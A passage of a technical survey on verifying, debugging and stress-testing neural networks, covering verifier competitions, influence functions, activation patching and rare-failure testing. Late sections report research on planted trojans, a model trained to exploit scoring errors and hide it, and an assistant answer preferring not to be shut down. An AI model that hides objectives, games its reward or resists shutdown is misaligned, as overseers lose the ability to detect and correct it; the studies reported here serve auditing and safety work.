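shows both steps. Each ReLU on its own can output anything from 0 to 1, so adding the ranges gives 0 to 2. The true range is 0 to 1, because the two ReLUs are never positive together, and the interval calculation ignores that connection. A verifier using only these intervals could not prove that f stays below 1.5.

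Splitting the inputs at zero fixes this. For x from −1 to 0, the first ReLU always outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, so the total lies between 0 and 1. The other half gives the same range. A ReLU is undecided if its input can be positive or negative within the current set of inputs. Here one split decides both ReLUs, but in general k undecided ReLUs can require up to 2ᵏ cases. The collision-avoidance networks have 300 ReLUs each, so checking one could require up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Katz and colleagues designed their Reluplex algorithm to split only when necessary, and found that it could ignore many of the ReLUs.

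A verifier can often avoid splitting by bounding each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. For an input z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2 and at least αz, for any slope α from 0 to 1. The upper lines for the two ReLUs in f add up to (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1. With the same α for both, the lower lines add up to 0. These bounds give the exact range of f, 0 to 1, because they are written in terms of x and the x terms cancel, whereas interval bounds drop x. The lower bound depends on the slopes chosen, and would be only −1 with α = 1 for the first ReLU and α = 0 for the second.

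Lines are not always enough. The function ReLU(x) − ½ReLU(2x) is 0 for every x, but on the same inputs the best lines of this kind show only that it lies between −1/2 and 1/2. A split at zero again gives the exact answer. The full method, called branch-and-bound, runs roughly as follows:

1. Calculate bounds on the output over the whole input set. If they lie within the permitted outputs, the property holds.
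2. Otherwise search for a counterexample, usually by following the gradient towards worse outputs. If the search finds one, the property is false.
3. If neither step settles the matter, choose an undecided neuron and divide the inputs into those that make its input negative and those that make it positive.
4. Repeat on each part until every part has a proof, a counterexample turns up, or time runs out.

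### The 2026 competition

Tool developers compare their verifiers every year on the same queries and on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 11 teams and 24 benchmarks in the regular track, with 467 networks and 3,373 queries. The previous edition had 8 teams and 16 regular benchmarks, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

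The winner in 2026 was α,β-CROWN, which combines line bounds, slopes tuned by gradient ascent, and branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 queries, or 94%, by proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. Some of its results:

| Benchmark | Task | Weights | Queries | Time limit per query | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | 186 | 116 seconds | 100% |
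| safeNLP | Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 | 20 seconds | 100% |
| VGGNet16 | Classifying images | 138 million | 18 | 20 minutes on average | 100% |
| TinyImageNet | Classifying images | 3.6 million | 200 | 100 seconds | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Classifying images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 100 seconds | 80% |
| Traffic signs | Classifying road signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 45 | 480 seconds | 80% |
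| ViT | Classifying images with a small transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 100 seconds | 61.5% |

The overall 94% is somewhat inflated because nearly a third of the queries come from safeNLP, whose network is tiny. Without that benchmark, the figure is 91%. The people who propose benchmarks also choose the queries, and often remove the easy ones, so neither figure is an estimate of how often a tool would succeed on a network outside the benchmarks.

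The number of weights in a network is a poor predictor of how hard its properties are to prove. VGGNet16 has about 2,000 times as many weights as the ViT networks, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, some of which let only a single pixel vary. The ViT networks have two or three layers, and their makers had already simplified them for verification. On the traffic-sign networks, whose weights are mostly restricted to +1 and −1, the tools solved 36 queries, all by finding a counterexample rather than proving the property.

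Finding counterexamples is also much easier than proving that none exist. A deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple searches for counterexamples and calculates line bounds, but never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. A developer can therefore find many bugs with the simple tool, but depends heavily on branch-and-bound to show that none remain.

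The properties being proved are narrow. In safeNLP, a language model turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network then classifies the list. One of its two datasets concerns people asking a chatbot whether it is human. The makers reworded each sentence, drew the smallest box around the resulting lists, and asked whether the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. It misclassifies at least one point in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but that point may not correspond to any real sentence. A proof for any of the other boxes covers only the small network, not the language model that produced the numbers. Nobody has yet written "gives no harmful advice" as a set of inequalities on outputs, which is another instance of the test oracle problem.

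### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is also a program and can have bugs. The competition gives 10 points for a correct result and takes away 150 for an incorrect one. Eight of the 13 tools had at least one incorrect result, a category that includes missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate had 955, which its author attributes largely to a late bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN 1 each.

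These numbers probably miss some false proofs. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed violation if the tool gives a valid counterexample, so a false proof is penalised only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the ViT benchmark, ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries and α,β-CROWN for 123, and no tool found a counterexample. The benchmark's makers had already removed nearly all the queries for which a gradient search could find counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. ACT may have a real advantage on transformers, but it solved only 24.5% of the CIFAR-100 queries against the winner's 80%, so its perfect ViT score needs independent confirmation.

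Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains queries with counterexamples designed to be hard to find by gradient search. α,β-CROWN found 45 of these counterexamples, PyRAT found 7 and CORA found none. Anyone who builds a network can evidently hide a behaviour from ordinary search, so a failed search is weak evidence that the behaviour is absent.

Tools can contradict each other without penalty. On 50 queries about a cruise-control system, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one query must have received both a proof and a counterexample. The likely reason is a rule that gives full marks to a counterexample whose output falls short of violating the property by up to 0.0001, but doesn't count it against other tools. The organisers need an allowance like this because most proofs concern exact real numbers,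 while the network rounds numbers when it runs.

Vibecheck came second overall, with 3,108 queries solved and no recorded errors. Its two developers had Claude Code write it over two months, so good verifiers apparently now take much less work to build. Confidence in their answers will have to come from another source, such as proofs that a separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues name requiring tools to output such proofs as a long-term goal.

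### From worst cases to trained networks

Verifying properties of neural networks is NP-complete, so every verifier will be slow on some networks unless all NP problems have fast solutions. Those networks might be artificial ones that training never produces. The theorem therefore doesn't show that useful networks can't be verified, though it is sometimes cited as the reason they can't.

Even artificial queries are not always difficult. The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark consists of random 3SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, translated into networks in much the way described above. Trying every assignment for 100 variables would take about 10³⁰ runs, yet four tools solved all 100 queries, each within about 100 seconds. The tools would presumably fail on much larger formulas, but these results show that a huge number of possible cases does not by itself make a query slow to solve.

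For trained networks, the best evidence comes from six image classifiers that Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained with a method intended to make verification easier. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each network, allowing 1,000 seconds per picture. It ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 queries (5%), and on 14% of the queries for the worst network. The failed runs alone took about 35 days of computing time. A sample of 60 of these queries, chosen to overrepresent the difficult ones, became a competition benchmark, and α,β-CROWN solved 63% of them.

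Training for easy verification also seems to reduce accuracy. The two networks trained to resist changes of 8/255 classify only about 57% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, while ordinary networks classify well over 90% correctly. Kaulen could prove that about 35% of the pictures were correctly classified and safe from such changes. Each proof covers one picture and its close neighbours, so it gives no guarantee for the next picture a camera takes.

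The number of undecided neurons explains these results better than the theorem does. If the input set is a small neighbourhood of one picture, most ReLUs may stay on one side of zero for every input in it. If only 20 of the 1,024 ReLUs in the 256-wide example network are undecided, there are at most about a million cases to check, each a linear program. A larger input set can leave hundreds undecided. The Relusplitter benchmark tests this effect by rewriting networks so that they compute the same function but have more undecided neurons. The two leading tools solved all of its queries, but SuperSimple solved only 43%. The difficulty of verifying a behaviour can thus depend on how the weights represent it.

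Better tools have made small networks much easier to verify. The original checks on the collision-avoidance networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 checks within the 116-second limit, and α,β-CROWN often needs about 2 seconds. Nothing comparable exists for a language model with billions of weights. The results on the small ViT networks suggest that attention is a serious obstacle even at much smaller sizes.

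### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

Branch-and-bound uses the weights without any account of what the network has learned. Mechanistic interpretability seeks such an account by working out from the weights which algorithm a network uses. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) showed on a toy problem that this can make a proof much shorter. The researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer and no feed-forward layer, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They then tried to prove a lower bound on each network's average accuracy over all possible inputs, whereas the competition's queries are not about average-case performance.

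There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can test them all. This takes about 2⁴⁷ FLOPs and gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average. Testing every input would quickly become impossible with longer inputs, since each number added to the input makes 64 times as many possible inputs.

The researchers found that the networks solve the task in a simple way. Attention gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by one, so the largest number gets most of the weight. The networks then copy the number they attend to most. The order of the four numbers hardly matters, and removing the part of the attention calculation that depends on position left the accuracy almost unchanged.

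One of their proofs uses part of this account. It checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last in the sequence, and one other. It assumes the worst case for the effects of position, then derives a bound for all the remaining sequences. The computation required now grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, 64³, multiplied by a much smaller factor for sequence length. This proof takes about 2²⁵ FLOPs, some 4 million times fewer than testing every sequence, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.31% on average.

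That is a large saving in computation, but the guarantee is much weaker than it looks as a limit on how often the network fails. The true failure rate is 0.08%, and the proof shows only that it is below 4.69%, nearly 60 times higher. Proofs that use more of the explanation of how the network works need even less computation, but their guarantees are weaker. One takes about 2²¹ FLOPs and guarantees 70.2% accuracy. Across 102 proof strategies, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network, and that more accurate understanding gave tighter bounds.

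A proof of this kind can therefore also test an explanation. If someone claims to know how a network works, they can try to turn the claim into a short proof, and a poor bound suggests that the claim leaves out something important. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this method because it measures both how accurate and how simple an explanation is. The paper also cites two later papers that use compact proofs, Wu and others (2024) and Jaburi and others (2025).

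The main obstacle is the part of the network that nobody can explain. In these transformers, the main pattern in the attention weights is about 600 times stronger than the next. A proof must still hold for the worst way in which the leftover terms could combine, even if they look like harmless noise, and this worst case grows quickly as they pass through successive parts of the network. With a cruder treatment of the leftover terms, two of the proofs that take little compute guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%, far below the 1.6% that random guessing would achieve. Gross and colleagues regard this compounding as a key challenge for the method, and a large language model would have far more unexplained parts than a one-layer transformer. Treating the leftover terms as random would give much tighter estimates, but they would no longer be guaranteed.

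## What common diagnostics cost on trained networks

Nobody can yet prove much about a large network, so developers mostly rely on measurements. They run the network on examples, compute its gradients, retrain it, or switch off parts of it. The computing these measurements require ranges from almost none to thousands of times what it took to train the network.

### A price list

A forward pass is a convenient unit of compute. A gradient takes about three units, because it requires a forward pass and then a backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic. Training therefore takes about three units for each example it processes.

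The compute figures below are for an invented but fairly typical small classifier. Training goes through 50,000 examples 20 times, which takes as much compute as 3 million forward passes. The developer measures the loss and its derivatives on 10,000 test examples, and the network has 10,000 internal components, such as neurons, to switch off. The figures are rough arithmetic, except the range of 3 to 5 training runs, which comes from *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025).

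| Diagnostic | Forward passes | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 10,000 | 0.003 |
| Gradient of the average loss | 30,000 | 0.01 |
| Curvature along one direction | 60,000 | 0.02 |
| Largest curvature values, in 100 steps | 6 million | 2 |
| Variation between random seeds, from 5 runs | 15 million | 5 |
| Effect of removing one training example, by retraining once | 3 million | 1 |
| The same for every training example | 150 billion | 50,000 |
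| Estimated effect of every training example on one output | 9 to 15 million | 3 to 5 |
| Effect of switching off each component, on one example | 10,000 | 0.003 |
| The same for every pair of components | 50 million | 17 |

Whoever can afford to train a network can also afford to measure its loss, gradients and curvature and to examine single components. These diagnostics take a small share of the training compute, and the share shrinks as networks grow. Take a language model with 100 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens of training text. Running it takes about 2 FLOPs per weight per token, and training it takes about 6. Measuring its loss on 10,000 texts of 1,000 tokens each therefore takes less than two millionths of the training compute, and 100 curvature steps on the same texts take about 0.1%. The share doesn't shrink for diagnostics that require retraining. The comparison with training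 is also little help to an outside researcher who has downloaded the weights and never had a training budget.

### Curvature without the full matrix

Curvature describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. Computing it in full takes one second derivative for every pair of weights, and these form a square matrix called the Hessian. The 256-wide example network has 327,680 weights, so its Hessian has 327,680², or about 1.07 × 10¹¹, entries. At 4 bytes each, the entries take up about 430 GB, compared with 1.3 MB for the weights. Because the matrix is symmetric, only about half of it needs to be stored, but that is still about 215 GB. The Hessian of a network with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries.

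Many questions can be answered using only the product of the Hessian H with some direction v, a list of 327,680 numbers specifying how far to move each weight. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v. A program can estimate it by computing the gradient slightly ahead of the current weights and slightly behind them, then dividing the difference by the distance between the two points. Automatic differentiation gives the exact product with a similar amount of computation, about that of two gradients.

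These products are enough to find the largest curvatures. An eigenvector is a direction for which Hv is simply a multiple of v, and the multiple, its eigenvalue, is the curvature along that direction. Suppose a network has only two weights, with curvature 10 along the first and 1 along the second. Starting from the direction (1, 1), repeated multiplication by H gives (10, 1), then (100, 1), then (1000, 1), so the direction soon points almost entirely along the sharper axis. The Lanczos method gets more out of the same multiplications by keeping every direction it has visited:

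1. Start with a random direction of length 1.
2. Multiply the current direction by H. Record how much of the result lies along the current direction.
3. Subtract the parts that lie along the current and earlier directions. Record the length of what remains, and rescale it to length 1 to get the next direction.
4. After k steps, arrange the recorded numbers in a k × k matrix. Its largest eigenvalues are usually very close to the largest eigenvalues of H.

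With 100 steps, the stored directions for the example network take up 131 MB. On 10,000 examples, the multiplications take about 4 × 10¹² FLOPs, or four seconds on the processor from the first section, which performs a trillion operations per second.

Developers care about the largest eigenvalue because, on a bowl-shaped loss with curvature λ, gradient descent diverges when the step size exceeds 2/λ (real training doesn't follow this rule exactly, as a later section explains). Lanczos gives much less information about the many directions in which the loss is nearly flat. This is a problem for tracing causes in the data, because one popular method uses the inverse of H, which is largest in those directions.

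### Variation between random seeds

Two runs with the same code, data and settings still produce different networks if their random seeds differ, because the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, warn that networks can behave drastically differently depending on the seed alone. A developer who sees a fault in one network therefore can't tell whether the training recipe produces it regularly or that run was unlucky.

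The only direct way to measure how much results vary between random seeds is to train the network repeatedly with different seeds. If the results are roughly normal, five runs estimate the standard deviation to within about 35%, and getting within 10% takes about 50 runs. Fifty runs are practical for a classifier that trains in 17 seconds, but fifty runs of BLOOM, at three and a half months each, would have occupied its 384 GPUs for more than 14 years. Developers of large models therefore usually study seeds on smaller models and hope that the results carry over.

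### Which training examples caused a behaviour

The obvious way to measure a training example's effect is leave-one-out retraining, which means removing the example, retraining, and comparing the two networks. Doing this for every example in a 50,000-example training set takes 50,000 runs, and even that is too few because results vary between seeds. Suppose removing one example shifts the loss on a test image by a hundredth of the standard deviation between seeds. With 20,000 runs that include the example and 20,000 that don't, the difference in average loss would still have a standard error as large as that shift.

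Datamodels spread the work better. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small pictures, giving each network a random half of the 50,000 training pictures. For any picture of interest they then fitted a simple formula:

predicted margin = θ₀ + (sum of θⱼ over the training pictures j that the network saw)

The margin is the network's score for the right category minus its highest score for a wrong one, and each θⱼ estimates what training picture j contributes to it. The fitting procedure pushes most θⱼ to zero, on the assumption that each prediction depends on relatively few pictures.

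On new random halves of the training set, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average results of actual training. The formula also helped identify training pictures whose removal would change a result. For half the test pictures, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training pictures (0.4% of the total) was enough to make networks misclassify the test picture, and so was relabelling 35. The datamodels also revealed test pictures with near-copies in the training set, which is a fault in a benchmark.

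Each of the 300,000 networks took 17 seconds to train on one A100 GPU, for a total of 59 days of GPU time. The same networks are used for all 60,000 pictures, so the average is only five short training runs per picture. Including runs for other subset sizes and a second dataset, the project trained about four million networks, which would be impractical with large language models.

Influence functions try to avoid retraining altogether. At the minimum of the loss, the examples' gradients balance out to zero. Giving an example z a little extra weight ε upsets the balance, and the network's weights shift until it is restored. If the shift Δ is small, then

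HΔ + ε∇L(z) = 0, so Δ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z)

where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. The effect on any measured quantity f is therefore about −ε∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z). With N examples, removing z corresponds to ε = −1/N.

The formula works well in easy cases, such as a network with a single weight. If the weight is fitted to ten numbers with a mean of 5, using half the squared error as the loss, the best weight is the mean and H is 1. When one of the numbers is 14, the formula predicts that removing it changes the weight by (5 − 14)/10 = −0.9. The true change is −1, since the other nine average 4. The formula also works well for logistic regression, a classifier without hidden layers. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, found that its predictions closely matched leave-one-out retraining on pictures of handwritten digits.

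Deep networks break its assumptions because training usually stops before reaching a minimum, there may be many equally good minima, and H may have no inverse. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) therefore replaces H with a related matrix that can't have negative eigenvalues and adds a small constant to its diagonal so that an inverse always exists. The paper also approximates this matrix by ignoring connections between layers and building each layer's part from two much smaller matrices and a list of corrections. This approximation, called EK-FAC, would need about 980,000 numbers for the example network instead of 1.07 × 10¹¹.

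Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to language models of up to 52 billion weights, using an approximation so that computing the inverse Hessian was no longer the bottleneck. The method still needs the gradient of every training text it considers, and computing those for a whole training set takes as much computation as the original training. They instead scanned samples of at least 10 million sequences for many questions at once, or used keyword matching to pick 10,000 candidates. Keyword matching takes little computation, but it misses texts that are related in meaning and share few words with the model's answer.

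Grosse and colleagues studied an answer in which an AI assistant said it would prefer not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the top-scoring texts only shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-weight model, the top text was a scene in which a spaceship's computer called Hal talks to its crew before a final departure. In the eight questions they examined in detail, an extra copy of any single text would, by their scores, multiply the probability of the answer by at most about 2.7. Someone debugging a model will therefore often fail to find a single document responsible for its answer.

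However, these scores have not been validated as measures of cause. Retraining would have taken too much compute, so Grosse and colleagues instead compared the scores with the effect of adjusting the finished network to an added text while penalising large changes to its weights or outputs. The scores agreed well with this substitute, but it may miss effects from earlier in training. The scores also covered only the feed-forward layers and the first stage of training, before any fine-tuning into an assistant.

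### Differentiating through the whole training run

MAGIC drops the assumption that training ended at a minimum. It treats the entire run as one calculation, from the weight given to each training example to the final output, and differentiates it backwards. It works back from the last training step, tracking how a small change to the network at each step would alter the output being studied, and adds to each example's score the effect that the example had through that step. The final score is the exact derivative of the output with respect to that example's weight, for that run with its seed fixed.

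Ilyas and Engstrom tested the scores by removing random sets of training examples, retraining, and checking whether the scores correctly ranked the resulting losses. They measured agreement by rank correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC reached 0.96 on CIFAR-10, while the best earlier methods reached about 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-weight language model, it reached 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance. The Gemma test covered only fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added weights. Agreement also fell as the share of removed data rose towards 20%, because a derivative is accurate only for small changes.

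MAGIC takes 3 to 5 training runs for each output it explains. For one CIFAR-10 picture, this took 15 minutes on one GPU, and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times longer. But EK-FAC takes barely any more time for additional pictures, so it becomes faster than MAGIC somewhere between 20 and 100 pictures. Explaining all 10,000 test pictures with MAGIC would take 104 days on one GPU.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, use the fact that the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. One backward run can therefore explain any weighted sum of outputs as easily as a single output, so a developer needs only one run to learn what caused the average loss on 1,000 bad answers. To explain each answer separately, their methods choose a few informative sums and estimate the individual scores from these, with an extra forward calculation for each.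 They report better results than existing methods with the same amount of computation, on CIFAR-10 and on a language model with 92 million weights.

### Why an exact derivative can still predict badly

Training from scratch is a harder test for MAGIC. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) taught small language models arithmetic using web text and four kinds of synthetic exercise. When they ran MAGIC over the full training of a model with 86 million weights, the derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5% at each backward step. Over 30,518 steps, that growth multiplies a number by more than 10⁵⁰. The largest number 32-bit arithmetic can normally represent is about 10³⁸, and nearly 45% of the scores overflowed. Capping the derivative made all the scores finite, but their correlations with retraining were only 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs, statistically indistinguishable from chance.

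The method worked very well over short stretches. In four 100-step stretches from the training of a 152-million-weight model, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99. With the smaller model, it fell to −0.08 when the stretch grew to 400 steps, but the batch size also changed, so length may not be the whole explanation.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found a similar pattern with an approximation that takes less compute. Most methods of this kind assume plain gradient descent, while most developers train with AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each weight's steps and carries momentum over from earlier ones. Correcting for AdamW helped in every test. On GPT-2, for example, the correlation with retraining rose from 0.48 to 0.84 at the lowest learning rate. But even with the correction, a network for handwritten digits scored only 0.09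 at the highest learning rate, against 0.79 at the lowest. Size can't be the main obstacle, because that network is tiny. Each step adds an error that grows with the step's size, and these errors accumulate over long training.

Even a correct score may be of little use for predicting the next run. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimizer, their rankings of the same blocks of text were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.09). A developer who wants to fix the training recipe therefore needs to know what causes a behaviour in networks trained that way, not just in one network. A blunter experiment was better at answering this. Lee and colleagues took a partly trained model and continued training it with one kind of material removed. Without worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of text at random.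 Without simple facts such as "88 × 2 = 176", it solved 126. Some of the effect of removing worked examples surely comes from their format, because they looked just like the test. The experiment took 18 short continuations of training, which is little compute, but the method only helps a developer who already suspects a few kinds of material.

Researchers can also test influence scores by changing the training data and measuring the effect. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that several recent studies of language models found only a weak match between the scores and these effects. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes how other researchers traced toxic output in a 160-million-weight model to its training documents. Removing the top 10% of documents cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half cut it by 33% but made the model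 noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The scores did contain a useful signal, but whole documents were too coarse a unit because their scores mixed real toxicity with common function words and stray odd tokens. When the researchers separated these and instead suppressed about 2% of tokens during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level.

### Switching off parts of a network

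A researcher can look for a fault's cause inside the network by changing an internal number and checking whether the output changes. The crudest version sets a neuron's output to zero. In activation patching, a more careful method, the researcher picks two similar inputs, only one of which triggers the fault, and records the network's internal numbers on the input that doesn't. They then run the input that does, replacing one component's output with the recorded one. If the fault disappears, that component carries something the fault depends on.

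Each replacement takes one forward pass, so testing 10,000 components takes about 10,000 passes per example. That is affordable. The trouble is that components can back each other up. Take two neurons a and b, each outputting 1, and let the fault occur when

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

equals 1. Setting either neuron to zero leaves the result at 1, so a search through single components would clear both. Only setting both to zero brings it down to 0. Testing all pairs of 10,000 components takes about 50 million passes. For the 100-billion-weight language model described earlier, that is about 0.8% of the cost of training for a single 1,000-token text, and 120 texts would cost as much as the training itself. Triples would take some 167 billion passes per text.

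Gradients reduce the computation here too. Multiplying each component's change by the derivative of the output with respect to that component estimates all 10,000 effects in a few passes. In the example with two neurons, though, both derivatives are zero, so this method misses the same fault.

After finding the components, somebody also has to understand what they do together. Finding the smallest circuit is NP-hard in general, as the previous section showed, but in practice human time is the more immediate limit. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku using a second, more readable model trained to imitate parts of its computation. They got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts. According to Anthropic's own summary, a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort, and the method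 captured only a fraction of the model's computation. Automated analysis may have reduced the hours since then, but someone debugging a particular failure still can't assume the method will explain it.

### Tests on planted faults

The resources these tools require matter little if the tools don't find faults. The fairest check is to plant a known fault and see whether the tool or the person using it finds it.

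In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues tested feature-attribution methods, which mark the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to the output. The methods could reveal that a classifier was relying on the background of a picture. They did not reliably identify mislabelled training examples, and some marked much the same parts of the input after the researchers randomized the upper layers' weights. People who were given the explanations and asked to judge whether a classifier was defective mostly relied on its predictions instead.

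Casper (2024), in *Practical Diagnostic Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, planted trojans, which are hidden faults that a particular trigger in the input sets off. He gave 16 feature-attribution tools pictures that already contained the trigger, which is much more help than a real debugger would get. Most were consistently no better at locating it than an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a picture without looking at the network. Tools that generate new trigger-like pictures from the network's internals did better, and they don't need an example of the fault. Even so, no technique helped people pick the right trojan out of eight options more than half the time. Guessing would get 12.5%, so the best tools clearly provide some information, but a developer rarely has a list of eight candidates that is guaranteed to include the real fault.

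Data attribution has a similar test, in which researchers know which training texts support a fact and check whether a method ranks those texts first. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that BM25, a standard keyword search that uses no information from the network, beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. BM25 may do well on this test by finding texts that state a fact, even if those texts didn't teach it to the model. Still, it takes so little compute that a debugger might as well try it first.

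The most encouraging result comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), a test on a whole language model. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained the model to exploit known errors in the scoring system used for its training, and to hide that it did so. Four teams who didn't know this tried to work out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, using a mixture of interpretability tools, searches of the training data and probing conversations. The fourth team failed; it could only talk to the model and had no access to its weights or training data.

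## Finding rare failures by sampling and search

The people who tested debugging tools on planted faults knew that a fault was there, but a developer about to release a network wants to find failures that nobody knows about. Running the network on many random inputs works well if it fails on one input in a thousand. Much rarer failures can take more computing to find than the network took to train, so researchers have looked for ways to choose test inputs that are more likely to cause failures.

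### What random testing costs

Suppose the network fails with probability p on an input drawn from D. The chance that N independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ᴺ, which for small p is about e^(−pN). To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs the chance that all tests pass to be 5%. This requires pN to be ln 20, or about 3, so the tester needs about 3/p tests.

Measuring p takes many more. Each test gives 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, with variance p(1 − p), so the average of N tests has a standard deviation of sqrt(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

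sqrt((1 − p)/(pN))

If p is 10⁻⁶, the tester needs 3 million passes to see one failure and 10¹⁰ passes to estimate p to within 1%. For the 256-wide example network, 3 million passes take about 2 × 10¹² FLOPs, or two seconds at a trillion operations per second. The 10¹⁰ passes take 6.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, or nearly two hours. For the 100-billion-weight language model of the previous section, with texts of 1,000 tokens, seeing one failure takes about 0.05% of the training compute, and estimating p to within 1% takes about 1.7 times the training compute.

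Often N tests show no failure. If p were above 3/N, this would happen less than 5% of the time, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/N. Even after a million clean tests, p could still be 3 in a million, which would mean 300 failures a day in a service that answers 100 million requests a day. The bound also assumes that the test inputs follow the same distribution as the real ones and that the oracle catches every failure. It applies only to the weights that were tested, so after a repair the tester must start counting again from zero.

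### Failure rates too low to test

Aircraft engineers faced this problem earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system that may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. A system exactly at that limit would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies side by side would still take about 114 years on average to produce one failure, and a reliable estimate would need several.

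Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts, one of which is to extrapolate from the effect of past repairs. In an earlier experiment, programmers removed bugs from a program one by one, and its failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 bugs, but at ten inputs per second it would take about 340,000 years to find the 23rd.

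The other shortcut is to have separate teams write the same program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two of them fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 such versions on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Tests also can't establish independence at the rates that matter. Versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours might fail together once in 10 million hours, which is 1,000 times as often as independence implies, and a century of testing would probably show no joint failure. ARC's example of three conditions also assumes that they are independent.

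Others have reached similar conclusions about software in general. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, writes that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

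These waiting times assume that tests run no faster than the system runs in use. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly, and a neural network on its own may be a similar case. At ten inputs per second, their requirement permits a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. Seeing one failure at that rate would take about 10¹⁵ passes of the example network, which is 22 years on one processor doing a trillion operations per second, or 8 days on 1,000 of them. It would be harder to supply 10¹⁵ realistic inputs and recognise a wrong answer to any of them. An input generator that leaves out one real situation in a million can't support a claim about one failure in 10¹⁵. And if the network controls a vehicle, each test is a whole simulated journey instead of a single pass.

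### Learning from weaker agents

By 2018, random testing was already too slow for some fairly small networks. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied two kinds of agent at DeepMind, both trained by reinforcement learning in simulators. One drove a car round a randomly shaped track and failed if it hit a wall. The other had to keep a humanoid body with 21 joint movements standing from a random starting pose, and failed if it fell. An episode is one drive or one attempt to stand.

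Among five agents of each kind, the median driving agent crashed once in 1,000 episodes, and the median humanoid fell once in 110,000. Training a humanoid took fewer than 300,000 episodes, but a tester would need about 330,000 for a 95% chance of seeing the median one fall at least once. A more ordinary test of 10,000 episodes would show no falls 91% of the time, and the tester might well conclude that the agent never falls.

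One remedy is to train a second network to predict which starting conditions lead to failure, but such a network needs many failures to learn from. Uesato and colleagues found them in the agent's own training, during which weaker versions of it had failed much more often:

1. During training, record each starting condition, how far training had progressed, how much random noise the training program added to the agent's actions, and whether the agent failed.
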